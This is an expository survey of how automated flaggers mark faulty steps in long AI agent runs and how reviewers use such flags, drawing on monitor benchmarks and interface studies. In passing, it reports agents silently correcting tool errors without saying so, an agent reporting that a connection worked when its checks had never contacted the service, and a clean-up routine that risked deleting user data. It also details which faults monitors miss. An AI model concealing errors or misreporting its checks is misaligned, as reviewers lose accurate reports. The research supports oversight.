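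Other flaggers would mark different steps. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts as an error every part of a run that introduces, relies on or finalizes a mistaken judgment, so the wrong answer at step 19 is an error too. A monitor that looks for choices the user should confirm might mark the choice of ranking but miss the oversight. A detector that looks for re-checking would record only whether an agent looked at the table again.

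A flagger's hit rate therefore depends on which steps count as errors. In the 200-step run with four faulty steps, a flagger that marked only the decisive error would have a hit rate of 100% if only that error counts, but 25% if all four faulty steps count.

### Decisive errors in failed runs

Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, uses a language model to work out which steps depend on which earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and chooses one step as the decisive error. They tested it on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and on 300 text-only runs from Who&When Pro, whose makers planted the errors. The table compares DeFA with a single prompt containing the whole run. The results are for GLM-5.2, the model that gave DeFA its best results.

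| | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |
| Who&When, single prompt | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Pro text runs, DeFA | 80.3% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Pro text runs, single prompt | 69.7% | 80.0% | 89.3% |

On Who&When, DeFA found the exact step almost three times as often as the single prompt, but the two methods were nearly even when a flag within three steps counted as correct. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single prompt did better on this looser measure, 72.8% to 69.0%. A reviewer who reads the steps around each flag would gain little from DeFA, the more elaborate method.

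The within-three figures also make both methods look more accurate than they are, because many of the runs are short. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the two parts of Who&When average 9 and 29 steps. In a nine-step run, a method that always flagged the middle step would be within three steps of the error unless the error was in the first or last step.

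Accuracy drops as runs get longer. DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. The 200-step run is longer than any of these. The single prompt also did far better on the Pro runs than on Who&When, so DeFA's 80% on the Pro runs is probably due more to the runs than to the method. Planted errors may be easier to recognize than natural ones.

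Newer models do better with a simple prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and three recent Claude models, which found the exact failing step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had reported similar accuracy, 46.0% and 29.1%, using a specialized method with older models. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. These classifiers usually located the failing step much more accurately than the models' own answers did, so better flaggers may not need larger models.

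The scores are low partly because errors spread from one step to the next. Rafi and colleagues explain that after an early mistake, later steps can be reasonable responses to wrong information, and language models often identify a step that passed the mistake on instead of the step that introduced it. DeFA's candidates included the labelled step in 83.2% of the Who&When runs, but it chose that step in only 52.7%. A display could flag all the candidates, which would catch more errors but also add false flags.

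*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the step a person labels as decisive often comes after the one where the wrong belief first entered a plan or fact sheet. Some automatic flags scored as wrong against these labels may therefore be more accurate than the labels.

### Runs that succeeded

Both test sets contain only failed runs, so they can't be used to measure how often a flagger would mark a step in a successful run. DeFA's task assumes that the run failed, so it always marks a step. On Who&When, each run has one labelled step and DeFA marks one, so its precision equals its exact-step accuracy, about 53%. Precision would fall to 26% if half of the runs were successful, and to about 5% if nine in ten were.

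The team would first need to know which runs had failed, and language models are not good at detecting this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a test of how well five models, each with five prompting strategies, detect false success. None had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the probability of ranking a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5.

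Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model to monitor a run as it unfolds and raise an alarm at the decisive error. They also tested it on 169 sound runs, and it raised false alarms on 4 of them (2.4%). That rate is per run, which makes it far stricter than the 5% per step in the 200-step example, where almost every sound run would get at least one false flag. To keep false alarms to 2.4% of 200-step runs, a flagger could wrongly mark only about one sound step in 8,000.

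A low false-alarm rate means little by itself, since a flagger that never raised an alarm would have a rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues' simpler training method produced a model that labeled every run safe, and they had to add a training stage to prevent this. Their sound runs were also unusually clean, because they discarded any successful run with an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its stated goal.

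Successful agent runs can still contain errors. Wang and colleagues had experts review 2,790 runs by research agents, divided into spans, or groups of consecutive steps with one objective. The experts found an error in 36.9% of the runs that ended with a correct answer. About 6.3% of spans in successful runs were faulty, compared with 17.4% in failed runs. A flag on a successful run may therefore be correct, and counting every such flag as a false alarm would understate the flagger's accuracy.

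These base rates are also well above the 2% in the 200-step example. A flagger with the same 75% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 76% on spans from failed runs and 50% on spans from successful runs. The base rate for single steps is probably lower, because one bad step can make a whole span faulty.

### Choices a user should confirm

Sun and colleagues tested monitors on a different target, decisions that a user would want to know about. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each. SilentSwap contains altered programs that still pass their tests. For SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task document, and the monitor had to find the program behaviour that the document no longer mentioned. FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. In one, the agent's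 clean-up routine risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor had to name the decision and cite the evidence for it.

Eight models read the original material without special preparation. Their scores run from 0 to 1, but the scales differ:

- On SpecGAP they scored between 0.12 and 0.49. This score combines the share of deleted requirements that a monitor found with the share of its findings that were correct, and it gives half credit for partial matches.
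- On SilentSwap they scored between 0.13 and 0.69 for explaining the changes. Each program has five alterations, and a monitor gets 1 for explaining all five, 0.5 for four and nothing for three or fewer.
- On FeedbackTrace they scored between 0.26 and 0.51 for naming the decision, again with half credit for partial matches. They cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions.

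A monitor that explained three of the five alterations in every SilentSwap program would have found 60% of the alterations but scored zero. So even within one benchmark, a monitor with a higher score is not necessarily better at flagging.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool that groups related evidence before the monitor reads it. The tool raised most scores, but the best result for naming the decision in FeedbackTrace was still only 0.52, and the best for citing evidence was 61%.

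Every example in these tests contained something to find. In a smaller test, only half of the examples contained a decision worth reporting, and three models judged whether each one did. The table gives their hit rates and false-alarm rates with the evidence tool, each based on 50 examples.

| | SpecGAP: hits / false alarms | SilentSwap: hits / false alarms | FeedbackTrace: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
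| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% / 22% | 86% / 58% | 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% / 20% | 88% / 22% | 58% / 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% / 16% | 76% / 12% | 54% / 16% |

FeedbackTrace comes closest to reviewing an agent run, and its results are poor. GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm on nearly every session, whether or not it contained a decision worth reporting. GLM-5.3 was more selective but missed almost half of these decisions. If one session in ten contained such a decision, only 27% of GLM-5.3's alarms would be correct. This estimate is rough because it relies on a 16% false-alarm rate, which comes from 8 sessions out of 50. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%.

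Flags on individual steps would be less accurate than this, because the test counted an alarm as a hit even if the monitor raised it over the wrong decision. A flag on the wrong step is little help to a reviewer. The models ran with reasoning turned off or set low, though, so they might do better with more reasoning.

Giving the monitor more context would probably not help much. In every FeedbackTrace failure that Sun and colleagues examined, the monitor's input already contained the evidence, but the monitor failed to identify its significance. Long histories made the problem worse. Without the evidence tool, three models cited correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

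### Flags that say an agent checked its work

Some flags describe what an agent did but not whether it was right. A "verified" badge, for example, means that the agent checked a result. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested how well such labels match the runs. The agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. A simple rule labelled a run as verified if the agent repeated an earlier calculation.

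One of the researchers read 81 runs, and their judgment matched this label on 67 of them, or 83%. But the researcher found real verification in only 6 runs, so a rule that never gave the label would have matched on 75. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was only 0.29.

The rule labelled 16 runs as verified, and 4 of those labels were correct, a precision of 25%. In most of the other 12, the agent repeated a calculation without checking anything, for example because it was stuck in a loop. The reviewer could see the automatic labels, which if anything should have increased agreement.

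Two other people then labelled 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with each other on the "verified" label in 30 runs, and their kappa was also 0.29. "Verified" is evidently too vague for people to apply consistently, and a better detector would not solve that. In all 40 runs, both people agreed with the automatic label on whether the final answer was correct.

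The rule also could not record silent corrections, so a reviewer would see a correct answer and no sign that a tool had failed. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent carried on with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Adeniji and colleagues found such corrections in runs by all eight models they tested. The agents silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the calculator errors whose effect the researchers could trace.

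A separate rule for silent corrections did better. Judged against the two annotators, 75% to 87% of its flags were correct, and it caught an estimated 50% to 71% of cases. So a flagger can find this behaviour reasonably well when someone has written a rule for it.

### How often raters agree

Every accuracy figure depends on labels that people or models had to agree on. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports moderate agreement about which of 125 agent actions are risky among three reviewers played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, was 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. This illustrates how much a risk label can depend on the rater's attitude, but it doesn't measure human agreement.

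Agreement between human raters varies widely across studies. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for errors in 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps in total and reached a kappa of 0.54, even though they had to support each error with evidence. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts labelled every step of much shorter runs, averaging about nine steps, and reached 0.77. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), raters gave the same score for the risk of an agent's tool calls 91.5% of the time, but this is raw agreement, which can be high when nearly all calls get the same score, as the 83% agreement on "verified" labels shows.

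People probably agree less on longer runs, although these studies also used different tasks and definitions. On a 200-step run, another competent reviewer would have judged some of the apparent false alarms to be real faults. If a team scores its flagger against one person's labels, the score partly reflects how closely the flagger matches that person's judgment.

### Faults likely to stay unflagged

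Automatic flags are most reliable when a fault leaves a definite trace, such as a failed command, an invalid tool call or an answer that differs from a known one. They are less reliable for omissions, which leave very little trace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* points out that a run with a missing step still looks like ordinary text and tool use, so detectors that look for loops or unusual patterns have little to find.

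Wrong information from a source that the agent can't check is just as hard to see. Adeniji and colleagues gave agents chemistry questions that required looking up molecular energies, and some lookups returned wrong values. The agents used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 traceable cases, and repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718. When the first lookup was wrong, they answered no more than about 4% of questions correctly. A slightly wrong energy looks like any other number, and no later step in these runs reveals the mistake.

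Other faults occur in steps that appear to succeed. In one of Sun and colleagues' test cases, an agent chose the classifier with the highest score without noticing that some of its extra training samples came from the validation data. In another, all four of the agent's checks passed, so it reported that a live connection to an outside service worked. The checks had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. A flagger that relies on scores and passed checks would leave both steps unmarked.

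Less common errors can be the most damaging. Wang and colleagues found that gaps in evidence were the most frequent error in research runs, but runs with rarer errors, such as skipping a check or settling on an early candidate, were more likely to fail. A flagger that developers tune to catch as many errors as possible could therefore miss these rarer ones.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72% of failed runs contain something before the failure that contradicts the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Automatically flagging contradictions could give reviewers a useful lead in up to 72% of failed runs. In the other 28%, nothing earlier contradicts the error, so a reviewer would need information from outside the run to catch it.

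## How flags behave when steps are folded into groups

Viewers for long runs often fold steps into groups, and closing a group hides its steps and flags. The viewer can put a rolled-up badge on the closed group to show that the flagger marked something inside.

A badge on a closed group prompts the reviewer to open it, and a missing badge suggests that there is no need to. On a flat list, a reviewer scrolling past an unflagged faulty step may still notice an odd number or file name. In a closed group, they have to click before they can see the step. Folding therefore makes every step in the group take more effort to check, and effort is one of the four terms in the SEEV model.

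### Twenty phases of ten steps

Suppose a viewer divides the 200-step run into 20 phases of 10 steps, and each of the four faulty steps is in a different phase. The flagger still marks 75% of faulty steps and 5% of sound ones, and its errors are independent. A phase gets a badge if any step inside it has a flag. A sound phase avoids a badge only if the flagger leaves all ten steps unmarked, so

chance of a badge on a sound phase = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

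For a phase with one faulty step, there are three possibilities:

- The flagger marks the faulty step, and the phase gets a badge (75%).
- The flagger misses the faulty step but marks at least one of the nine sound ones, so the phase gets a badge only because of a false alarm: 0.25 × (1 − 0.95⁹), or about 9%.
- The flagger marks nothing, and the phase gets no badge: 0.25 × 0.95⁹, or about 16%.

On average, about ten phases get a badge, and between three and four of those contain a fault. A badge raises the chance that a phase contains a fault from 20% to 34%, and a missing badge lowers it to 6%. A badge is much weaker evidence than a flag on a single step, which raises the chance of a fault from 2% to 23%. A reviewer who reads every step in the badged phases will read 98 steps, almost half the run.

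Larger groups make the badge less informative, because false alarms add up.

| Steps in the group | Badge if sound | Badge if one step is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 75% |
| 5 | 23% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 84% |
| 20 | 64% | 91% |
| 50 | 92% | 98% |

Nearly every group of 50 steps has a badge, so a badge gives a reviewer almost no information about whether the group contains a fault. Few faults are in groups without badges for the same reason, but a reviewer who opens every group with a badge has to read nearly the whole run. For badges to appear on only 10% of groups without faults, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 1% in groups of 10 and 0.2% in groups of 50.

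Folding can also reduce the number of faults reviewers find. Suppose reviewers never open a phase without a badge, and in the phases they do open, they detect 89% of flagged faults and 42% of unflagged ones, the rates from the experiment with circled letters. Because they would miss every fault in the closed phases, they would find about 71% of all faults, compared with 77% on a flat list and 63% without flags.

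### Phases that share a blind spot

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that retries a failing command five times may set off five false alarms in one phase. When false alarms cluster, fewer sound phases get a badge, so the 40% figure may be too high. Faults can cluster too, since one mistake often leads to others. If all four faulty steps were in the same phase, that phase would get a badge more than 99% of the time.

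A flagger's misses are more dangerous when they fall in the same group. Dividing a run by objective, as *Marathoner* does, puts steps of the same kind together. A debugging phase is full of failed commands, which a flagger detects easily. When the agent plans an experiment, though, it may set the sample limit and the scoring rule without any command failing. A flagger that can't detect bad design decisions will leave that whole phase unmarked, and the reviewer will have no reason to open it.

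Phases also differ in length. Under the "any flag" rule, a sound phase of 50 steps is four times as likely to get a badge as a sound phase of 5. If debugging takes 50 steps and choosing the scoring rule takes 5, the badges will draw reviewers to the debugging even when both phases are sound.

### The right phase and the wrong step

In the 9% case, the reviewer opens a phase that contains a fault, but the flag inside is on a sound step. They check that step, find nothing wrong and move on. The badge was correct when counted by phase, but it may even have done harm, because the reviewer now considers the phase checked.

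Checking the flagged steps in a phase reveals little about its other steps. If every flag in a badged phase turns out to be false, the chance that the phase contains a fault is still about 5%, almost the same as the 6% for a phase with no badge. A viewer that greys out phases after the reviewer opens them would make these two kinds of phase look very different.

Opening the phase at least puts the faulty step on the screen, where the reviewer may notice it. A misplaced flag may then have the same effect as a circle around the wrong letter, which made people with the better cues less likely to find the target. Reading the steps just before and after the flag helps only a little, because a single false flag placed at random in a ten-step phase is next to the faulty step one time in five. If the viewer jumps straight to the flag when the phase opens, the reviewer may never see the rest of the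 phase.

The flagger misses one fault in four. A little over a third of these missed faults fall in this middle case, and the rest are in phases without a badge. A team that checks only whether badges appear on faulty phases would count the middle case as a success and report a hit rate of 84%, although the flagger catches only 75% of faults.

### Counts, severity and shares

A viewer can use a stricter rule than "any flag", such as requiring at least two flags or basing the badge on the most serious flag in the group. To compare these rules, suppose the viewer colours a flag red if its score is above the strict cutoff from the earlier table, which flags 50% of faulty steps and 1% of sound ones. The other flags are amber.

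| Rule for a badge | Sound phases with a badge | Faulty phases with a badge | Badges per run | Badges on faulty phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 40% | 84% | 9.8 | 34% |
| Two or more flags | 9% | 30% | 2.6 | 46% |
| At least one red flag | 10% | 54% | 3.7 | 59% |

Requiring two flags works badly for phases with a single fault, because the phase gets a badge only if a false alarm accompanies the correct flag. The red-flag rule catches many more faulty phases and produces about as many false badges. Requiring two flags may work better when one mistake causes several faulty steps.

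The viewer could also show the number of flags in each phase and let the reviewer decide. A phase with no flags has a 6% chance of containing a fault, compared with 30% for a phase with one flag and 46% for a phase with two or more. The viewer should show the length of the phase next to the number of flags, because a fault-free phase of 50 steps has 2.5 flags on average.

Under a highest-severity rule, the closed phase takes the colour of its worst flag. A red badge is informative about whether the phase contains a fault, but an amber badge leaves the chance at about 20%, the same as before the reviewer saw any badge. Amber still distinguishes the phase from one with no badge, but reviewers may take it as a sign of trouble. Severity can also describe how bad a fault would be rather than how likely it is. A scanner might mark every possible leaked password as critical even if most of its matches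 are harmless. If the viewer shows only the highest severity on the closed phase, a doubtful match like this could hide a well-supported but less serious flag in the same phase.

A rule based on the share of flagged steps corrects for phase length, but too strongly. If a badge requires flags on 20% of the steps, one false alarm is enough to badge a four-step phase, while a 50-step phase needs ten flags and would almost never get a badge for one faulty step. The rule may suit a reviewer who wants to know which phases went badly overall, but it is a poor way to find one decisive mistake.

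People who mark groups by hand don't agree on a rule either. Tsandilas and schraefel (2007), in *Bubbling Menus*, asked six people to highlight useful commands in a copy of Microsoft Word's menus. Two highlighted every menu they had used at least once. Others highlighted a menu only if it held enough frequently used commands, such as more than two. One highlighted Edit but not File, an important menu whose commands were used less, because the researchers' selection tool worked less well with both highlighted.

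Whatever rule it uses to assign badges, the viewer also has to show at the phase level which phases contain steps the flagger never checked. If the flagger skips 50 of the 200 steps at random, the chance that a phase without a badge contains a fault rises from 6% to about 10%. A warning on every phase with an unchecked step would appear on about 94% of them, so a count such as "7 of 10 steps checked" would be more useful.

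### Menus that mark the way to a command

The closest experiments to rolled-up badges come from research on software menus, which also hide items until someone opens them. Tsandilas and schraefel's first study had 16 people select items from nested menus. The software highlighted a few items at each level, but a submenu contained highlights only if the item leading to it was highlighted. The highlights were correct all the way to the target in 85.7% of tasks for one group and 28.6% for the other. The highlighted menus were about 20% faster than ordinary menus for the first group and 14% slower for the second.

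People in the second group often paused before moving the mouse into the menu, apparently to decide whether to use the highlights. Some gained nothing even when the highlights were correct. This suggests that frequent errors make people slower to use correct highlights, but the evidence isn't firm. The two groups contained different people, and on tasks with correct highlights, the benefit over ordinary menus did not differ reliably between the groups.

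The design included a version of the middle case, because in 15 of every 35 tasks in the second group the highlight was right at the top level but wrong further in. The paper doesn't report separate times for these tasks, although those times would show what happens when a badge leads someone to the right group and then to the wrong item. The experiment also provides little evidence about missed faults, because the target was labelled "CLICK ME" and nobody had to judge whether it was the right one. In addition, the menus made highlighted items easier to hit with the mouse as well as easier to see.

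An earlier experiment tested what happens when software makes unmarked items harder to reach. Tsandilas and schraefel (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, asked 12 people to find countries in lists of 50. The software gave four or eight countries a coloured background, and the target was among them in 100%, 80% or 60% of tasks. In half the conditions, it also shrank the other entries from 18 pixels high to as little as 3, and a lens enlarged them as the pointer passed over them.

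Shrinking the unmarked countries made the task slightly faster when the highlights were always right. When the highlights were sometimes wrong, people took longer to find unmarked countries in the shrunken lists than in the normal ones, and they made 105 selection errors, compared with 42. Many of these errors probably came from trying to click very thin items, a problem that closed groups don't have. But a closed group goes further than shrinking by hiding unmarked steps until the reviewer opens it.

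People sometimes overlooked a highlighted target and realized this only after searching the whole list. Searches for highlighted targets took more than 8 seconds in 78 of 1,728 cases at 60% accuracy, in 36 at 80%, and never at 100%. Reviewers who open a phase could likewise glance at a correct flag, dismiss it and search elsewhere. Nine of the 12 participants also believed the 60%-accurate highlights were wrong more than half the time, so people may trust a flagger less than its accuracy warrants.

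### What people notice about items that software doesn't promote

Adaptive menus predict which commands someone will want and make those easier to reach. In a study of 36 people, Findlater and McGrenere (2008) found that highly accurate adaptive menus improved performance and satisfaction, especially on small screens, but made people less aware of the full set of items. They worried that users would find it harder to learn about new features.

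*Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces* (Findlater, 2009) describes three studies of this trade-off. Personalized menus could affect how many unused features people recognized afterwards and how well they did on new tasks that needed those features. Awareness of what they haven't used matters more for reviewers than for people using a word processor, who can do without commands they never need. A reviewer has to approve the whole run, including phases they never opened. If they don't know what the agent did in those phases, they can't judge whether the flagger would have caught a mistake there. A recognition test after the review, mixing real actions from unmarked phases with invented ones, would show how much of the run the reviewer took in.

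Hiding unmarked items briefly may do less harm than hiding them until someone clicks. *Ephemeral Adaptation* (Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues, 2009) tested menus in which predicted items appeared at once and the others faded in, over half a second in the final design. Across two experiments with 48 people in total, these menus were faster than ordinary ones when 79% of predictions were correct, and not significantly slower when 50% were. Colour highlighting was not measurably faster than an ordinary menu, even at 79% accuracy.

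That last result seems to conflict with the large savings from highlighting in long lists. One likely reason is that people selected the same few commands repeatedly and soon learned where they were, so there was little search time to save. A reviewer opening a run for the first time doesn't know where anything is, so coloured flags should help more. The results for fading menus also concern only speed, because everyone knew which command they were looking for, while a reviewer usually doesn't know which fault to look for.

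### Where current viewers put their marks

In Magentic-UI, the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, a collapsed plan step shows a summary of the actions inside it. A summary that reports success can discourage the reviewer from opening the step, so it may work like a "no problems" badge.

The viewer by Adeniji and colleagues shows each run as a card with several labels. The closed card shows whether the agent recovered from a tool error, whether the error mattered to the answer, whether the agent checked its work and whether the answer was correct. Opening the card shows the steps, with a flag where the agent silently replaced a wrong tool result. Separate labels give the reviewer more information than a single "any flag" badge, but a wrong label can also create a more specific false belief. Human reviewers found the "verified" label the least reliable.

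The card also has a small timeline with a coloured block for each step, so the reviewer can see the run's overall structure without opening it. But the width of a block depends on how long the step took, so a choice that takes the agent a second, such as setting a sample limit, would be a sliver next to an hour of computation.

Atlas, the viewer that Suh and colleagues built after their interviews, arranges a run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Its branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and give the reason for each ruled-out path. These marks show the agent's decisions and don't indicate errors. The overview folds neighbouring ruled-out paths into a single tile, and zooming in shows each path and its reason.

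Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat log and a file viewer. They rated Atlas higher for understanding the agent's decisions (median 6.0 against 3.8). The chat log contained the same deferred and ruled-out directions, but participants often failed to find them there. Eight of them treated the paths the agent had set aside as options they might return to. For these eight, a tile of ruled-out paths is worth opening even though it has no warning.

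Suh and colleagues didn't measure whether people found more faults, and they state that the study does not establish better verification accuracy. In a week of free use afterwards, though, one participant caught a misleading chat summary. It suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for watching several agents at once. Different types of action look different in its activity feed, and helper agents appear as small figures that open to show their own steps. Another model, called the manager, can audit a run against a list of criteria and either mark it solved or send the agent back to work. The "solved" mark applies to the whole run, and a reviewer could easily take it to mean that no step inside needs attention.

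Eight people used AgentGUI and an existing dashboard to answer questions about agent runs. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and were 93% accurate, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the other dashboard. They answered questions such as how long a stage took or what files it produced, and they knew from the quiz where to look. The study therefore tested how quickly people can look something up, not whether they would notice a fault that no one had asked about. A separate experiment found that one audit by the manager helped small agents finish more of their tasks, but the scoring was based on whether the required files were present.

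The test of *HANSEL* came closest to measuring missed faults. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built *HANSEL* for checking the answers of web-browsing agents. It groups consecutive steps at the same web address into one page, and a language model picks out the pages that the agent's answer depends on. *HANSEL* shows these pages with the relevant parts highlighted in red. The highlights mark what the agent relied on, whether it was right or wrong. The other pages appear only in the full record of the run.

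Across 96 runs, the model selected 227 of 497 pages. About 80% of its selections were correct, and it found 86% of the pages that two researchers had judged necessary for checking the answer. The other 14%, about 29 pages, would be missing from the reviewer's main view. Some faults, such as forgetting to sort results by price, also have no page of their own to highlight, although the unsorted results may reveal the mistake.

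Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces also included the full record. With HANSEL, people went to the selected pages straight after reading the answer in 54 of 56 trials. On the trials they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it.

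When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted a correct one in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and in 17 of 28 without it, a difference far too small to be reliable. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale across all trials. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

The tests of AgentGUI and Atlas didn't count missed faults. HANSEL's test did, but its results don't separate faults on the selected pages from faults elsewhere. In one task, the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the search location is the kind of detail HANSEL highlights. Finding that fault shows a highlight can help people notice a mistake in the highlighted text. To learn whether people miss more faults on pages the viewer leaves out, researchers would have to compare the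 same fault on a selected page and on an unselected one.

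## What reviewers of code and agent work do with marks and passed checks

No published experiment seems to have varied how often the flags on an agent's steps are right and counted the faults that reviewers missed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey on reviewing AI-written code, lists controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among the work still to be done. The closest evidence comes from developers who reviewed code alongside automated comments or passed tests, and from a few small studies of people checking an agent's work.

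*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a tool for following data-science agents, is the design most like a flagged run with folded steps. It divides the agent's log into stages, shows them at any of five levels of detail, and attaches warnings to the suspicious ones. In a study with fifteen people and three conditions, those using MUSE finished in 17 minutes on average, 35% and 9% faster than the other two groups, and felt more confident about their results. With so few people, the 9% difference (under two minutes) could easily be chance. The study didn't compare accurate warnings with inaccurate ones, so it can't show what people do when a warning is wrong or missing.

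### Starting from ChatGPT's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring missed faults. The researchers planted issues such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors in programs of 75 to 528 lines, and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers did a third of the reviews from scratch and started another third from a review by the ChatGPT of that time. For the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written to cover every planted issue but presented as automatic.

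| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the supplied review | none | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the developer's final review | median 50% | median 50% | usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines commented on, across 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
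| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT gave developers 42% of the planted issues before they began, yet they finished level with developers who had no help. The detection formula, D = h × d1 + (1 − h) × d0, suggests how. Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. If they kept the same share of the planted ones, then

0.50 = 0.42 × 0.89 + 0.58 × d0, so d0 ≈ 0.22

Developers aided by ChatGPT found an estimated 22% of the planted issues that it missed, while unaided developers found about half of all planted issues. The estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians. It probably also overstates the harm, because ChatGPT may have missed mainly the harder issues, which unaided developers would often have missed too.

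The aided reviews were longer, mostly because they included minor points. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the other issues ChatGPT raised. None of the differences in time or confidence was reliable.

The number of lines covered by each review did not clearly differ, so the drop from 484 lines to 371 does not show that each developer looked at less code. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review tended to comment on the same lines as one another more than unaided developers did. If a team assigns two people to the same agent run and shows both the same flags, the second reader may therefore add less than the team expects. The experiment recorded only where people commented, so a developer may have read other lines and found nothing to say.

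In a sense, Tufano and colleagues compared two flaggers, with hit rates of 42% and 100%. But a flagger that marks every issue leaves no unmarked ones for the reviewer to miss. The experiment didn't include the dangerous case, a flagger that is nearly always right but overlooks something serious. Each developer also used each kind of review at most once, so they had little chance to learn how far to trust it.

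Review tools have improved a great deal since then. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on changes to public software that contained known bugs. The best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. Agents did much worse on a company's private code, where they more often needed to know about the rest of the project. These bugs differ from the planted issues in the 2024 experiment, so the hit rates aren't directly comparable. But if a tool caught 72% of the planted issues and developers behaved as before, the developers would find about 70% of them, well above the 50% found unaided.

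It is uncertain whether developers would behave as before. In the experiment with circled letters, people became worse at finding unmarked targets when the cues marked more of the targets. Yang and colleagues measured only the agents, and they still cite the 2024 experiment for evidence on how people respond to automated reviews.

At a Swedish company, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared automated reviews that appeared upfront with an assistant that developers could question when they wanted. The developers generally preferred the upfront reviews, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The study reports their preferences, which may not match what helps them find the most faults.

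Tufano and colleagues describe two older experiments, which suggest that a mark can either hurt or help the search for other faults. In one, 106 people reviewed a change that affected several files, and they were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the list. A flag could therefore make faults in other steps less likely to be found by moving those steps to the end of the review. In the other, with 85 people, seeing someone else's review comments helped reviewers find certain kinds of bugs that they would otherwise have overlooked. So a mark on one fault can also remind a reviewer to look for more of the same kind.

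### Labels that claim no fault

Some marks single out a piece of work without suggesting that anything is wrong with it. They help show how much of a flag's effect comes from the mark itself.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but a highlighted header attributed some segments to an AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each segment had this header for only some of the participants.

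People spent longer looking at labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a complex 25-line segment and about 5 seconds on a six-line segment, but made almost no difference on the simplest code. The eyes' jumps between resting points were equally long with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time but did not review more thoroughly. They treat short jumps as the sign of thorough reading, but someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length, and the second reading can reveal a mistake.

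Suspicion may not explain all of the extra time either. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some switched between the prompt and the code to check that the two matched. A flag with an explanation would give reviewers of agent runs a similar check to make.

The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure whether people found them. They also compared viewing times only for the segments that could carry a label, so the results don't show whether the extra 15 seconds reduced the time people spent on the rest of the file, which is an important question for research on flagging agent steps.

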